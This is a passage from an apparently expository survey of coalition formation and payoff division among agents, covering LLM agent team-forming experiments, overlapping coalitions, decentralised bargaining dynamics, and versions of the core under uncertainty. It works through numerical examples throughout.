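Agents built on language models pose a further difficulty because they may rank the same two teams differently when asked twice. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* tested six such agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. These 2024 models are far behind those in use at the end of 2026.

In each episode, the agents formed teams to answer one question that called for mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. In each round, the agents saw the current teams, each said whether it would rather stay or move, and one agent moved. The episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds, in which case it counted as unstable. The experiment ran each of 200 questions twice under each of six conditions, for a total of 2,400 episodes.

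| How the agents chose teams | Episodes ending Nash stable |
|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% |
| Direct question about preferences | 41.8% |
| Always the highest immediate value per member | 52.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% |
| Guided reasoning about teams | 73.2% |

With the guided prompt, an agent had to list the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each team would do and how much effort coordination would take, and then state a preference. Agents given this prompt repeated their answer 86% of the time when asked again, compared with 64% for agents given the direct question. The accuracy of the teams' answers rose from 72% to 81%.

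More stable groups did not always perform better. With only Claude agents, 81.2% of episodes ended in a stable partition, but accuracy was 74%. The mixed group was less stable and more accurate. The stability rate fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

The paper proves that agents moving one at a time will reach a Nash-stable partition if they meet these conditions:

- Any two teams that an agent could join are either worth the same to it or differ by at least some amount δ.
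- Whenever an agent gains by moving, the total value of all the teams rises as well.
- An agent ranks two teams correctly whenever their values differ by more than ε, and ε is less than δ/2.
- An agent always gives the same answer to the same question.

The total value is then a potential, so the moves must end. But the tested models don't meet the condition on ε. The paper puts δ at about 0.08, so ε would have to be below roughly 0.04, and the measured values were between 0.14 and 0.22. For agents this unreliable, the paper has a weaker result, which predicts stability in at least about 35% of episodes. The observed 73.2% is well above that, but this is a weak test because one factor in the prediction was estimated from the experiment's episodes.

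A more serious problem is that the 73.2% measures how often the agents' stated preferences settled down, and doesn't show that their owners had nothing to gain by withdrawing them. The paper's formula takes the best score in the team for each skill, averages these scores, subtracts a coordination cost that grows with team size, and splits the result equally among the members. With the paper's skill scores, every agent gets between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in a pair, and even less in a larger team. The only Nash stable partition is therefore the one in which all six agents work alone, yet the agents formed teams of about two members on average.

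### Agents that split their effort

A hedonic game puts each agent in one team, but a server with spare capacity or a firm with several vans can work on several tasks at once. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues, 2010) lets agents divide their resources among several teams. It also brings back payments in a limited form. A team's members can divide its earnings as they like, but an agent that contributes nothing to a team gets nothing from it.

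Their running example can be read as two construction companies, with 4 units of labour in company 1 and 6 in company 2. A large project takes 5 units and earns 15, and a small one takes 4 units and earns 10. There are plenty of both. Working alone, company 1 can earn 10 and company 2 can earn 15. Together they can complete two large projects, P and Q, and earn 30, but only if at least one company splits its labour between the two.

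When teams overlap, a company can leave one project and stay in another, so it has to consider what its partner will let it keep. Chalkiadakis and colleagues define three versions of the core, which differ only on this point:

- In the conservative core, an agent that changes its contribution to any shared project loses its income from every project it shares with agents that stay.
- In the refined core, it keeps its income from the projects to which its contribution is unchanged.
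- In the optimistic core, it can also reduce its contribution to a project and stay in it. The project may then have to switch to a smaller task. The partners that stay take what the agreement promised them, and the agent gets whatever is left.

The three agreements below all earn 30 and pay each company 15 in total. In each pair of numbers, company 1 comes first.

| | Labour in P | Labour in Q | Pay from P | Pay from Q | Stable in which cores |
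|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement I | 1, 4 | 3, 2 | 7, 8 | 8, 7 | Conservative |
| Agreement II | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 12 | 12, 3 | Conservative, refined |
| Agreement III | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 7, 8 | 8, 7 | All three |

All three agreements are in the conservative core because neither company can make more than 15 alone. Under agreement I, company 2 can take its 4 units out of P and use them to finish a small project, which earns it 10. If it also keeps its 7 from Q, it has 17, so agreement I is not in the refined core.

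Agreement II prevents this, because a company that leaves one project frees at most 3 units, too few for any other project. But company 2 can leave Q, where it earns only 3, and also take one unit out of P. The 4 units left in P are enough for a small project that earns 10, of which company 1 takes the 3 it was promised and company 2 keeps 7. Company 2 earns another 10 with the 4 units it has freed, for a total of 17 again. Under agreement III, company 1's promised share is 7, so the same move leaves company 2 with only 3 from P and a total of 13.

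So an agreement can be easy or hard to break even when the companies' total incomes are the same. It is harder to break if neither company can free enough labour for a new project by leaving an old one, and if neither earns most of its money from one project. This extra stability does not reduce efficiency here. Chalkiadakis and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, every agreement in the conservative core maximises the total value, as does every agreement in the other two cores, which lie inside it.

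The right core depends on what the partners would actually do. Under agreement I, company 1 has good reason to expel company 2 from Q if company 2 leaves P, because company 1 would earn only 8 by staying in Q but could earn 10 by using its 4 units in a small project of its own. Company 2 could then earn at most 15 alone, so it would gain nothing by leaving P. When expelling a partner would cost the others money, they may not do it, and an agreement that is only in the conservative core is then less stable than that core suggests.

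### Moves that must lower the total cost

The switch rule lets a player move if the player itself gains. *Heterogeneous AAV Logistics Task Allocation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test for delivery drones. New orders with time limits arrive while the drones are flying, a drone can serve several orders, and several drones can share a heavy order. In one simulated case, a 60 kg pickup needed the full capacity of all four drones, which could carry 30, 10, 10 and 10 kg.

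The drones take turns. On each turn, a neural network trained by trial and error in simulated deliveries picks a task, and the drone tries to add it to its route, or to drop it if it is already there. The change goes through only if it lowers a combined measure of undelivered loads, delays and flying expenses across the whole arrangement. A list of earlier arrangements keeps the drones from returning to one of them.

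This process must eventually stop, because every accepted change lowers the total cost and the number of possible arrangements is finite. In simulations with 32 drones and 80 tasks, its plans had an average total cost 39.76% lower than those of the next best method, which also formed overlapping teams but used hand-written rules to choose tasks.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the final arrangement is Nash stable, but their proof counts the changes in every drone's cost as part of the moving drone's own cost. A drone's cost and the total cost therefore always change by the same amount, so the total serves as a potential function. That definition is reasonable for a fleet with one owner, which is consistent with the flight tests, where a single ground station allocated the tasks to four small drones in a room and sent them their routes.

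With several owners, the process still converges, but an owner may want to break the final arrangement. Suppose an owner could save 10 by dropping a distant delivery, but this would cost the others 15. The rule rejects the change because the total cost would rise by 5, even though the owner would benefit from it. The rule can also accept a change that costs one owner 10 and saves the others 15, which that owner would refuse if it had the choice.

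In both cases the others could pay the owner 12, and everyone would be better off than under the arrangement the owner prefers. The owners would then have a reason to accept the cheapest arrangement, but they would first have to agree on the payments.

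## Bargaining over payoffs without a coordinator

To agree on payments that no group will reject, the owners need to know what each group could earn by itself. Suppose that any agent can calculate this for any group, given enough time, and that the owners can pay one another. Using only messages to one another, the agents must then calculate these values and agree on a division in the core, meaning one that gives every group at least what it could earn by itself.

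### Sharing the work of valuing coalitions

A set of n agents has 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, and each agent belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them. For parcel firms, valuing a coalition means planning the joint rounds of all its vans. If each of twenty agents values every coalition it could join, together they do about 10.5 million calculations for only about a million coalitions.

Between 1995 and 1998, Onn Shehory and Sarit Kraus published versions of an early method for sharing this work. Their agents negotiated over who would value which coalitions. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (Payne and Riley, 2026) describes several weaknesses of the method. The negotiation could take exponentially many messages, several agents might value the same coalition, and nothing ensured that the agents did similar amounts of work.

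Later methods replaced the negotiation with a fixed rule that lets each agent work out which coalitions it should value. One rule gives each coalition to its lowest-numbered member. With twenty agents, the first then does half the work, while the last values only itself. A fairer method, DCVC, lists the coalitions of each size in a fixed order and divides each list equally among the agents. But an agent may then have to value a coalition it doesn't belong to. It has no reason to do that carefully, and it may gain by reporting a false value.

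Under Payne and Riley's rule, each agent values only coalitions it belongs to, and the number of coalitions per agent differs by at most one. The agents are arranged in a circle, and each applies the same list of patterns from its own position. With six agents, for example, the pattern "myself, the next agent, and the one two places after that" gives agent 2 the coalition of agents 2, 3 and 5, and gives agent 3 the coalition of agents 3, 4 and 6. A few patterns, such as "every second agent", give the same coalition from several positions, so the rule names one agent to value each of those coalitions. For the parcel firms, A values itself and its pair with B, B values itself and its pair with C, C values itself and its pair with A, and one of them also values all three together.

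In tests with up to 25 agents, DCVC listed the coalitions about two to six times as fast. That difference hardly matters when valuing each coalition takes a realistic amount of time.

Dividing the work of calculating coalition values equally among the agents doesn't help much as their number grows, because each new agent doubles the number of coalitions. Each agent has to value about 52,000 coalitions when there are twenty agents, and about 27 billion when there are forty.

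The rule also removes the need for messages only when agents decide who does what. In a group of twenty, an agent has valued just a tenth of the coalitions it belongs to and must get the other values from other agents. A has good reason to value its pair with B carefully, but also to overstate the result, because a higher value would leave less for C. Manisterski, David and colleagues (2006) proved in *Forming Efficient Agent Groups for Completing Complex Tasks* that when agents' costs are private, and so can be misreported, no general protocol can always find the best allocation, leave every agent willing to take part and balance its budget.

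### Raising and lowering aspirations

Agents can also bargain without valuing all the coalitions in advance. In the method that Hamed and Shamma (2023), in *Distributed Learning Dynamics for Coalitional Games*, propose, an agent stores only its current coalition, if it has one, and its aspiration, which is the payoff it currently asks for. Aspirations move in small steps of a fixed size δ. In each round:

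1. One agent, chosen at random, picks a random group that includes itself and asks the other members for their aspirations.
2. It adds up these aspirations, its own aspiration and δ. If the total is no more than the group's value, the group forms. The proposer raises its aspiration by δ, and any coalition that has lost a member breaks up.
3. If the total is too high, the proposal fails. A proposer with no coalition then lowers its aspiration by δ, though never below what it could earn alone. A proposer that already has partners changes nothing.

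Suppose the parcel firms start with the equal split of the 90 and use steps of 5. One possible sequence is:

| Round | Proposal | Aspirations plus 5 | Group's value | Result | Aspirations of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | All three together | 30, 30, 30 |
| 1 | A to B | 65 | 70 | A and B leave C | 35, 30, 30 |
| 2 | C to A and B | 100 | 90 | Fails | 35, 30, 25 |
| 3 | C to A and B | 95 | 90 | Fails | 35, 30, 20 |
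| 4 | C to A and B | 90 | 90 | All three together | 35, 30, 25 |
| 5 | B to A | 70 | 70 | A and B leave C | 35, 35, 25 |
| 6 | C to A and B | 100 | 90 | Fails | 35, 35, 20 |
| 7 | C to A and B | 95 | 90 | Fails | 35, 35, 15 |
| 8 | C to A and B | 90 | 90 | All three together | 35, 35, 20 |

The final division is in the core, so no further proposal can succeed. Chance determines which core division the firms reach. If A had made the last proposal instead of C, the result would have been (40, 35, 15).

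Hamed and Shamma prove that this process reaches a division of payoffs in the core with probability one whenever a core exists, provided the steps are small enough to reach such a division exactly. Their definition of the core also allows agents to form separate groups, in case the grand coalition produces less value than those groups would.

The proof takes any core division as a target, which the agents don't know. If some group could still gain by forming, at least one of its members must be asking for less than its target payoff. When that member proposes the group, the member's aspiration moves one step closer to the target. If no group can gain but the agents are asking for too much in total, some agent without a coalition must be asking for more than its target payoff. When that agent's next proposal fails, its aspiration also moves one step closer. Once the aspirations add up to the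 right total, a few more proposals bring the agents into the right groups. From any starting point, such a run of proposals has at least some fixed positive probability, so it must happen eventually.

Reaching a stable division may take a long time, and the proof gives no useful limit on the number of rounds. Each round requires little communication, since the proposer contacts at most n − 1 others, plus any agents whose coalition has broken up. But if twenty agents have reached a division that only one particular group of ten can block, a random proposal will name that group about once in a million rounds.

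The agents also can't easily tell when they have finished. A long run of failed proposals may mean that they have reached the core, or that nobody has yet proposed a group whose members could do better on their own. A coordinator would also have to check the coalitions before declaring the bargaining over.

If the core is empty, the process never settles. When the three firms can make only 75 together, A and B may pair up with aspirations of 40 and 30, leaving out C, which is asking for 10. C lowers its aspiration to 5, A leaves B to join C, and C goes back up to 10. B then drops from 30 to 25, A returns to B, and B goes back up to 30. The aspirations hardly change, but one firm is always left out. The firms could agree to stop at a fixed time, when the members of any existing coalition could receive what they were asking for and the firm left out would get nothing.

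Hamed and Shamma tested the method on random task allocation problems with 10 agents and 20 tasks on a 9 × 9 grid. Each task needed some of five skills, and tasks that needed more skills were worth more. A coalition could do one task, and its value was the task's worth minus the distances its members had to travel. Only the agents made proposals and asked for shares. About half of the random problems had a core.

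On 50 problems that did, the test compared the method with three others in which an active agent searches for its best available coalition. These agents need to know everyone's demands and the whole coalition structure. The simplest of the three settled very quickly, but sometimes outside the core. Hamed and Shamma report that their method could reach the best total value even when some messages announcing a coalition's breakup were lost. Total value rose faster at first when messages were lost, because agents that wrongly believed they still had partners didn't lower their aspirations.

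This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the test measured the total of the agents' aspirations, which can be much higher than what they earn. After round 5 in the table, the firms' aspirations add up to 95, more than the 90 they could make, while A and B earn at most 70 and C earns nothing. Lost messages can also keep the aspirations of unemployed agents high. The proof that the process ends in the core is better evidence for the method than these curves, but it doesn't cover lost messages.

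Agents that share a goal have an easier problem, because they don't have to agree on payoffs. In *Decentralized Coalition Structure Formation for Interdependent Tasks Allocation* (Ahmadoun, Bonzon and colleagues, 2021), agents pass around a token that carries the best plan so far, and each holder may change the plan if this improves a score common to them all. With up to 100 agents and 20 tasks, the plans were close to the best possible. But if the agents had different owners, none would have a reason to make a change that helped only the others.

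### Markets with two sides

In Hamed and Shamma's method, a proposer must know what a group is worth and learn what its members want. *Evolutionary dynamics and equitable core selection in assignment games* (Nax and Pradelski, 2012) has neither requirement when each deal pairs one agent from each side of a market. For example, the owner of a shipment knows only the most it would pay for each van, and the owner of a van knows only the least it would accept for each shipment.

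From time to time, an agent becomes active and meets a random agent from the other side. Each makes a bid that would give it at least its aspiration. If the bids allow a deal that benefits both, the agents trade at a random price between the two bids, and their new payoffs become their aspirations. Any former partners become single. Otherwise, an active agent that already has a partner keeps its aspiration, while a single one may lower it.

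The two shipments and two vans from the earlier example show how this can repair a bad match even though none of the owners knows any of the four gains. Shipment 1 starts in van 1, where the gain of 50 is split 25 each, and shipment 2 starts in van 2, where the gain of 20 is split 10 each. The owner of shipment 1 meets the owner of van 2. They want 35 between them and can make 40, so they agree on a price that gives them 27 and 13. This leaves shipment 2 and van 1 unmatched. Their owners also want 35 between them and can make 40, so they settle on 12 and 28. The two meetings raise the total gain from 70 to 80, the highest possible, and the new division is in the core.

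In harder problems, a single agent often has to lower its aspiration by one unit, take a partner from another agent and regain the unit. The displaced agent must then do the same. Nax and Pradelski use chains of such moves to prove that the process reaches the core in finite time with probability one from any starting point. The core of such a market is never empty, so the proof doesn't need to handle that case.

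The agents need no common information beyond the rules and the unit of currency, and each round takes only two bids. Nax and Pradelski also find that when payoffs are subject to small random shocks, the process favours a fairer part of the core. In that part, each matched agent's payoff is midway between the highest and lowest it could get in the core, given what the others receive.

*Distributed Learning Dynamics Converging to the Core of B-Matchings* (2024) extends the approach to agents that can have several partners at once. It treats each agent as several copies, each with its own aspiration, and proves that a procedure for rearranging matches and shifting gains between copies reaches the core in a finite number of steps.

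*Market sentiments and convergence dynamics in decentralized assignment economies* warns that markets of this kind may take exponentially long to settle, even though the time is finite. Pradelski (2014) explains how this can happen in *Decentralized Dynamics and Fast Convergence in the Assignment Game*. Two agents who ought to trade may be asking for slightly too much between them, and neither will lower its demand while it has another good option. In his example, those options disappear only when a row of other agents all have high aspirations at the same moment. Each agent's aspiration moves up and down at random, so every agent added to the row roughly doubles the expected wait.

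Pradelski's solution is a "market sentiment", a signal that presses first on one side of the market and then on the other. An agent on the side under pressure accepts slightly less if it has no better alternative. An active agent can also scan the whole other side for an acceptable partner. With N agents on each side, a largest possible gain of w\* from any pair and a currency unit of δ, the expected number of rounds is at most proportional to

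$$N^3 \cdot \max\{N,\; w^*/\delta\}.$$

If the market doubles in size, this limit rises at most sixteenfold, which is much slower than exponential growth. But for 100 agents on each side, N⁴ is already 100 million. The theorem also excludes markets in which certain sets of matches have exactly equal total gains. Pradelski gives an example in which such a tie leaves the process stuck outside the core.

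All agents must also share the same sentiment. In a labour market, a boom or a recession may provide it, since firms and workers notice the same news. Software agents would need a common clock or someone to broadcast the signal, so a small part of the coordinator's job would remain.

### Averaging proposals with neighbours

An agent can propose a complete division, rather than only its own share, and adjust it after seeing what others propose. In *Dynamic Coalitional TU Games*, Bauso and Nedić (2011) define an agent's acceptable divisions as those that divide the whole of v(N) and give every coalition the agent belongs to at least that coalition's value. Any division that all the agents find acceptable is in the core, because every coalition has at least one member, and that member accepts only divisions that give the coalition at least its value.

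In each round, an agent averages its own proposal with those of its neighbours, the agents whose proposals it can see at the time. If the average isn't acceptable to it, it switches to the nearest division that is. Suppose the parcel firms all see one another's proposals, give them equal weight and begin by claiming the whole 90:

| Round | A proposes | B proposes | C proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
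| Start | (90, 0, 0) | (0, 90, 0) | (0, 0, 90) |
| 1 | (35, 35, 20) | (35, 35, 20) | (30, 30, 30) |
| 2 | (35, 35, 20) | (35, 35, 20) | (33.3, 33.3, 23.3) |
| 3 | (35, 35, 20) | (35, 35, 20) | (34.4, 34.4, 21.1) |

The average of the opening claims is the equal split. A and B reject it because it gives them 60 together when they could make 70, so each proposes a split that moves 10 from C to the two of them. C finds the equal split acceptable and proposes it. From then on, the gap between C's claim and 20 shrinks by two-thirds each round, and after six rounds the claim is within five cents of 20.

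The agents don't all have to be in contact at once. In Bauso and Nedić's simulations with three agents, only one pair exchanged proposals in each round, and the pairs took turns. Their proof requires that the contacts link all the agents over some fixed number of rounds. It also requires that the weights each agent gives to proposals add up to 1, and that the weights its own proposal receives add up to 1. This gives the agents equal influence in the long run. Two agents can meet the condition on weights by each giving the other's proposal a weight of one half, but in larger groups the agents have to agree on the weights.

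Every agent must know v(N) and the value of every coalition that includes it. If twenty agents all exchange proposals, a round takes 380 messages with twenty payments in each. Finding the nearest acceptable division is harder, because each agent must account for the values of more than half a million coalitions. The proposals approach agreement but may never reach it exactly, and Bauso and Nedić do not prove a limit on how long it takes to get close. They ran their simulations for 100 rounds.

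When the core is empty, the firms reach a standoff. If the three can make only 75, A insists on (45, 25, 5), B on (35, 35, 5) and C on (35, 25, 15) from the second round on. The average of these proposals is about (38.3, 28.3, 8.3), which in this example is also the least-core division. A mediator might suggest it as a compromise, but nothing in the method leads the firms to accept it.

*Payoff distribution in robust coalitional games on time-varying networks* (Raja and Grammatico, 2020) allows other ways of adjusting the average. For example, an agent may go past the nearest acceptable division to a point further inside its acceptable set. In another method from the paper, each agent adjusts the average towards the core itself, which requires knowing the values of all coalitions, including those it doesn't belong to. In an example with three firms sharing 8, this method ended at (2.4, 3,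 2.6), while the one based on each agent's own coalitions ended at about (2.33, 2.83, 2.83). Both divisions are stable, but firm 2 receives less and firm 3 more under the second, solely because of the choice of method.

Raja and Grammatico's larger test involved six households or businesses that generate electricity and pool their batteries. An aggregator, a company that manages the pool, calculated what every group of members could save and sent the members the figures. The members then bargained over the division themselves, because an aggregator might favour some members when choosing among the core divisions. But such an aggregator might also be tempted to adjust the figures.

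These methods guarantee that nobody wants to leave the final division, but an agent may still gain by breaking the rules during the bargaining. Suppose A ignores the averages and proposes (50, 40, 0) in every round. That division is in the core, so B and C find it acceptable, and their own proposals move closer to it each time they average the proposals. A ends up with 50 instead of 35, and C gets nothing. Raja and Grammatico acknowledge the related problem that their core-based method may require an agent to make proposals it would not itself accept. They suggest that a central authority could offer incentives to follow the procedure.

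Both papers also let the values of the smaller coalitions vary from round to round, while v(N) stays fixed. If the highest possible values still leave a core, and those values keep recurring, the agents converge on a division that is stable at all the values. Such a division can leave weak agents with little. If A and B can make 85 without C on trade-fair days but only 55 on ordinary days, C gets at most 5 every day, although C adds 90 − 55 = 35 on ordinary days. In one of Bauso and Nedić's simulations, three agents shared 10. Alone, agent 1 could earn between 4 and 7, agent 2 between 0 and 3, and agent 3 nothing. The only division stable at all these values was (7, 3, 0).

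When no division is stable at the highest values, Bauso and Nedić let the agents bargain over the average of the values seen so far. In another simulation, agent 1 could earn between 4 and 9 alone and agent 2 between 0 and 5, so at their highest values they would together claim 14 of the 10 available. At the average values of 6.5 and 2.5 there was a core, and across 50 runs the agents settled on average at (6.6, 2.6, 0.8). But agent 1's solo value was equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 9, so about 48% of the time it could earn more alone than the 6.6 it received. The parcel firms' fixed contract for (42, 33, 15) has the same weakness.

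## Agreements made before the outcome is known

Shares that vary by day keep the parcel firms together where a fixed contract fails, but they make C's income unsteady. An owner who dislikes risk would give up some income to avoid these swings. Agents can often protect one another from them, because one has a good day when another has a bad one. This protection is itself a gain from cooperation, but it depends on promises that someone will regret once the outcome is known.

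### Two periods

*Transferable Utility Games with Uncertainty* (Habis and Herings, 2011) models the problem in two periods. In period 0, the agents discuss how to divide their gains without knowing which state will occur. A state is one way the world can turn out, such as a fair day or an ordinary day. In period 1, the agents learn the state $s$ and play an ordinary cooperative game in which a coalition $C$ can earn $v_s(C)$.

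A plan gives each agent $i$ an amount $x_{i,s}$ in each state. Ex ante, before the state is known, the agent judges the whole plan by

$$u_i(x_i) = \sum_{s} u_{i,s}(x_{i,s}),$$

where each term rises with income. Expected utility, which weights the utility of each amount by the probability of its state, has this form. Ex post, once the agent knows the state, only the amount in that state matters to it.

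The agents can make binding deals in period 1 but not in period 0. *Stochastic Bankruptcy Games* (Habis and Herings, 2012) gives as one reason that a court may be unable to verify which state occurred. The model leaves out deposits and repeated dealings, which might give an agent another reason to keep its word. Someone or something must still enforce the period 1 deals, so the model removes only part of the central authority.

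Most models of uncertain cooperation assume that agents stick to what they agreed in advance. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) surveys these models and identifies the one by Habis and Herings as the notable exception. Charnes and Granot developed the earliest of the models in the 1970s. In it, a coalition promises payments that it will probably be able to afford. If the actual total differs from the total promised, Granot's simplest adjustment scales all the payments up or down in proportion. The agents accept the adjusted payments, even if some of them could earn more elsewhere.

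Ieong and Shoham, working in artificial intelligence, considered stability both before and after the outcome is known. For agents that care only about average income, a plan is in their ex ante core if every coalition receives at least its average value. A plan is in their ex post core if, in every state, every coalition receives at least its value in that state. The parcel firms' fixed contract meets the first condition but fails the second on fair days.

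If every state has a stable division, agents that care only about their average payoff can agree on a plan that no coalition gains by leaving in either period. This is because a coalition that gets at least its value in every state also gets at least its value on average. A large operator with thousands of small jobs may come close to caring only about averages, because its good and bad days largely cancel out. The difficulties below arise when owners dislike risk.

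### Insurance that nobody can promise

Habis and Herings give an example with two agents and two equally likely states. Suppose agent 1 runs on solar power and agent 2 on wind. On a sunny day, agent 1 can earn 100 alone and agent 2 nothing, and on a windy day the reverse is true. Together they earn 100 on either day, so cooperation doesn't raise their total income and can only offer them insurance.

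That insurance can still be worth a lot. Suppose each owner's utility is the square root of its income. An owner working alone gets 100 half the time and 0 the rest, for an expected utility of 5. A certain income of 25 would give the same utility, so 25 is the certainty equivalent of the random income. If the agents share equally, each gets 50 every day, which is twice that certainty equivalent.

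On a sunny day, agent 1 is supposed to hand over 50 of its 100, but it can leave and keep everything. Agent 2 can do the same on a windy day. The core contains only (100, 0) on sunny days and only (0, 100) on windy ones, so the only stable plan provides no insurance. Before the weather is known, both owners would prefer equal sharing, but they can foresee that it would collapse.

The uninsured plan is ex post efficient, which means that it distributes all of $v_s(N)$ in every state. It is not ex ante efficient, because both owners prefer another plan in period 0. With transferable utility, a core division still maximises total income in each state. But the agents can transfer money only within a state, so an agent who wants to move income from sunny days to windy ones needs a partner's promise.

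Some insurance is still possible if working together also raises income. Suppose the total is still 100, but an agent can earn less than 100 alone on its good day. The agent can then credibly promise to hand over the difference between 100 and what it could earn alone, because it would lose the joint gain by leaving.

| Income alone on a good day | Most the agent can promise to hand over | Certainty equivalent for each owner |
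|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 25 |
| 90 | 10 | 40 |
| 80 | 20 | 45 |
| 50 or less | 50 | 50 |

The first 10 of joint gain provides most of the benefit, because it goes to an owner who would otherwise have nothing. Full insurance requires far more joint gain, enough that each agent depends on the other for at least half the total even in its own best outcome.

### What a group that leaves may expect

*Core Concepts for Dynamic TU Games*, by Kranich, Perea and Peters (2005), deals with a known sequence of games and defines three versions of the core for it. Habis and Herings (2009), in *Cooperation Under Incomplete Contracting*, compare five versions for an uncertain economy in which agents trade goods and can enforce some contracts. All except the classical core require that no coalition can do better by leaving once the state is known. They differ in what a coalition that leaves in period 0 may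 expect to do in period 1:

| Version of the core | What the leaving coalition may expect | Stable plans for sun and wind |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Any division of its income in each state, with every promise kept | Equal sharing, among others |
| Strong sequential | The same, although its members could break their promises | None |
| Weak sequential | Only divisions that its own members would still accept in period 1 | Each agent keeps its own income |
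| Two-stage | No further deals, so that members have only their own resources and any enforceable payments | Each agent keeps its own income |
| Segregated | The same exchanges in period 1 as before, adjusted for any new contracts | Each agent keeps its own income |

The classical core allows equal sharing because it ignores period 1. The strong sequential core rejects equal sharing because it would break down in period 1. It also rejects the uninsured plan, the only one the agents could keep to, because both agents would prefer equal sharing. This leaves the strong sequential core empty. The weak sequential core ignores objections based on agreements that the agents could not keep. Since it counts fewer objections, it contains every plan in the strong sequential core and may contain more.

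Habis and Herings consider the segregated core too permissive. In one of their examples, it includes a plan that gives an agent a utility of about 2.95, although the agent could get 3 by keeping its own goods throughout. The agent doesn't leave because the definition assumes it would still have to make the exchanges the plan sets for period 1. The two-stage core has a different flaw, because members of a coalition that has just left together would probably go on dealing with one another.

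### Departures that would last

In the weak sequential core, only credible departures count. Habis and Herings define them in steps, starting with the smallest coalitions:

- A departure by a single agent is credible if the agent gains by it.
- A departure by a pair is credible if both agents gain and neither would then have reason to leave the pair, either in period 0 or in any later state.
- A departure by a larger coalition is credible if all its members gain and no smaller group within it would then have a credible departure of its own.

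The word "credible" in the last condition matters. Kranich and colleagues had allowed any further departure to discredit the first one, even a further departure that would not itself last. Habis and Herings (2010), in *A Note on The Weak Sequential Core of Dynamic TU Games*, showed that this rule can protect a bad plan. Their example has two successive periods, but the same thing happens with sun and wind if an agent can earn 90 alone on its good day.

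Suppose the agents start with the uninsured plan, which gives 100 to whichever has a good day. Both would prefer a plan of 90 and 10, and neither would later leave it. Both would like equal sharing even better, but it would collapse the first time one of them had a good day. The older definition still rejects the plan of 90 and 10, and every other improvement that would last, because both agents prefer equal sharing. It therefore counts the uninsured plan as stable, while the corrected definition does not.

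Nobody has to go through all these steps to test a plan. Habis and Herings prove that a plan is in the weak sequential core if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. In every state, the division is in the core of that state's game.
2. No coalition has a plan of its own that all its members prefer in period 0 and that is, in every state, in the core of the game played by those members alone.

The parcel firms' day-dependent shares meet the first condition but can fail the second. Suppose fair and ordinary days are equally likely and all three owners have square-root utility. The firms could change their shares from (48, 38, 4) to (47.5, 37.5, 5) on fair days, and from (36, 28, 26) to (36.5, 28.5, 25) on ordinary days. Each firm would earn the same on average with less variation, so all three prefer the new shares. Under these shares, no group gains by leaving on either kind of day.

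C would like more than 5 on a fair day, but no stable division gives it that much. The new plan raises C's certainty equivalent only from about 12.6 to 13.1, compared with 15 for a steady payoff of 15.

### Three agents with no stable plan

Even the weak sequential core can be empty. In another example from Habis and Herings, three risk-averse agents face two equally likely states:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All three |
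|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 5 | 50 | 10 | 140 | 20 | 140 | 150 |
| State 2 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 140 | 140 | 20 | 150 |

In state 1, agent 2 can make 140 with either of the others, while agents 1 and 3 can make only 20 together. Agents 1 and 2 must get at least 140 of the 150, so agent 3 gets at most 10. Agents 2 and 3 must also get at least 140, so agent 1 gets at most 10. Agents 1 and 3 must get at least 20 together, so each gets exactly 10, and the core is the single point (10, 130, 10). In state 2, agents 1 and 2 swap roles, and the core is (130, 10, 10).

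Any stable plan must use these two divisions, which give agents 1 and 2 either 10 or 130 each, depending on the state. They can instead leave together in period 0 and take 70 each in both states. They prefer this because, with square-root utility, the random income is worth only as much to each of them as a certain income of about 53. Their departure is credible because neither can earn more than 50 alone. No plan is therefore stable, and the weak sequential core is empty.

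Agent 3 earns 10 whether the others stay or leave. But it competes for the stronger agent in each state, which drives the weaker agent's earnings down to 10. Agents 1 and 2 leave to escape this competition.

But they escape it only if their departure is final. In their 2010 note, Habis and Herings say they implicitly assume a coalition that leaves can no longer work with outsiders. The credibility test for uncertain games has the same limit, since it considers only groups within the departing coalition. Without this limit, agent 3 could approach agent 2 in state 1 and offer it 120 of the 140 they could make together. Agent 2 would then abandon agent 1, and the promise of 70 each would be worthless. The assumption is reasonable for firms that merge their depots and sell the spare ones, but much less so for software agents that can contact a former partner at any time.

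### When every state's game is convex

A stable plan always exists if the game in every state is convex, meaning that an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. Habis and Herings prove this by lining the agents up in the same order in every state and paying each agent what it adds to those ahead of it. Because each game is convex, no group gains by leaving once the state is known.

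Now consider a coalition C that might leave in period 0, and let $i$ be the member furthest back in the line. Write P for all the agents ahead of $i$. For C's new plan to last, its other members must receive at least $v_s(C \setminus \{i\})$ in every state. What is left for $i$ is at most

$$v_s(C) - v_s(C \setminus \{i\}) \;\le\; v_s(P \cup \{i\}) - v_s(P).$$

The inequality follows from convexity, because everyone in C except $i$ is also in P. The right-hand side is what $i$ already receives, so $i$ can't gain in any state and has no reason to join the departure. The proof assumes only that agents prefer more income to less, so it holds whether owners enjoy or dislike risk.

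The order of the agents has to be the same in every state. Suppose two firms save 30 a day by sharing a sorting depot. If firm A comes first in one state and firm B comes first in the other, the plan pays A 0 and B 30 in the first state, and A 30 and B 0 in the second. Both firms would rather have 15 every day, which is also stable in each state. With a fixed order, the second firm gets 30 in both states, so it would never agree to switch to 15.

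So the theorem guarantees stability but not fairness or insurance. In the depot example, the first firm in line gets nothing in any state. The game with sun and wind is also convex on both kinds of day, and its only stable plan insures nobody.

Habis and Herings also tried to weaken the condition to permutational convexity, which requires convexity along only one order. This is not enough, even though the proof uses only one order. The three-agent example is permutationally convex for the order 3, 2, 1, and paying the agents in that order gives the core division in both states. The proof still fails because, in state 1, agent 1 adds 90 to agent 2 alone but only 10 to agents 2 and 3 together. Agent 1 can therefore do better in a smaller group, which convexity would rule out.

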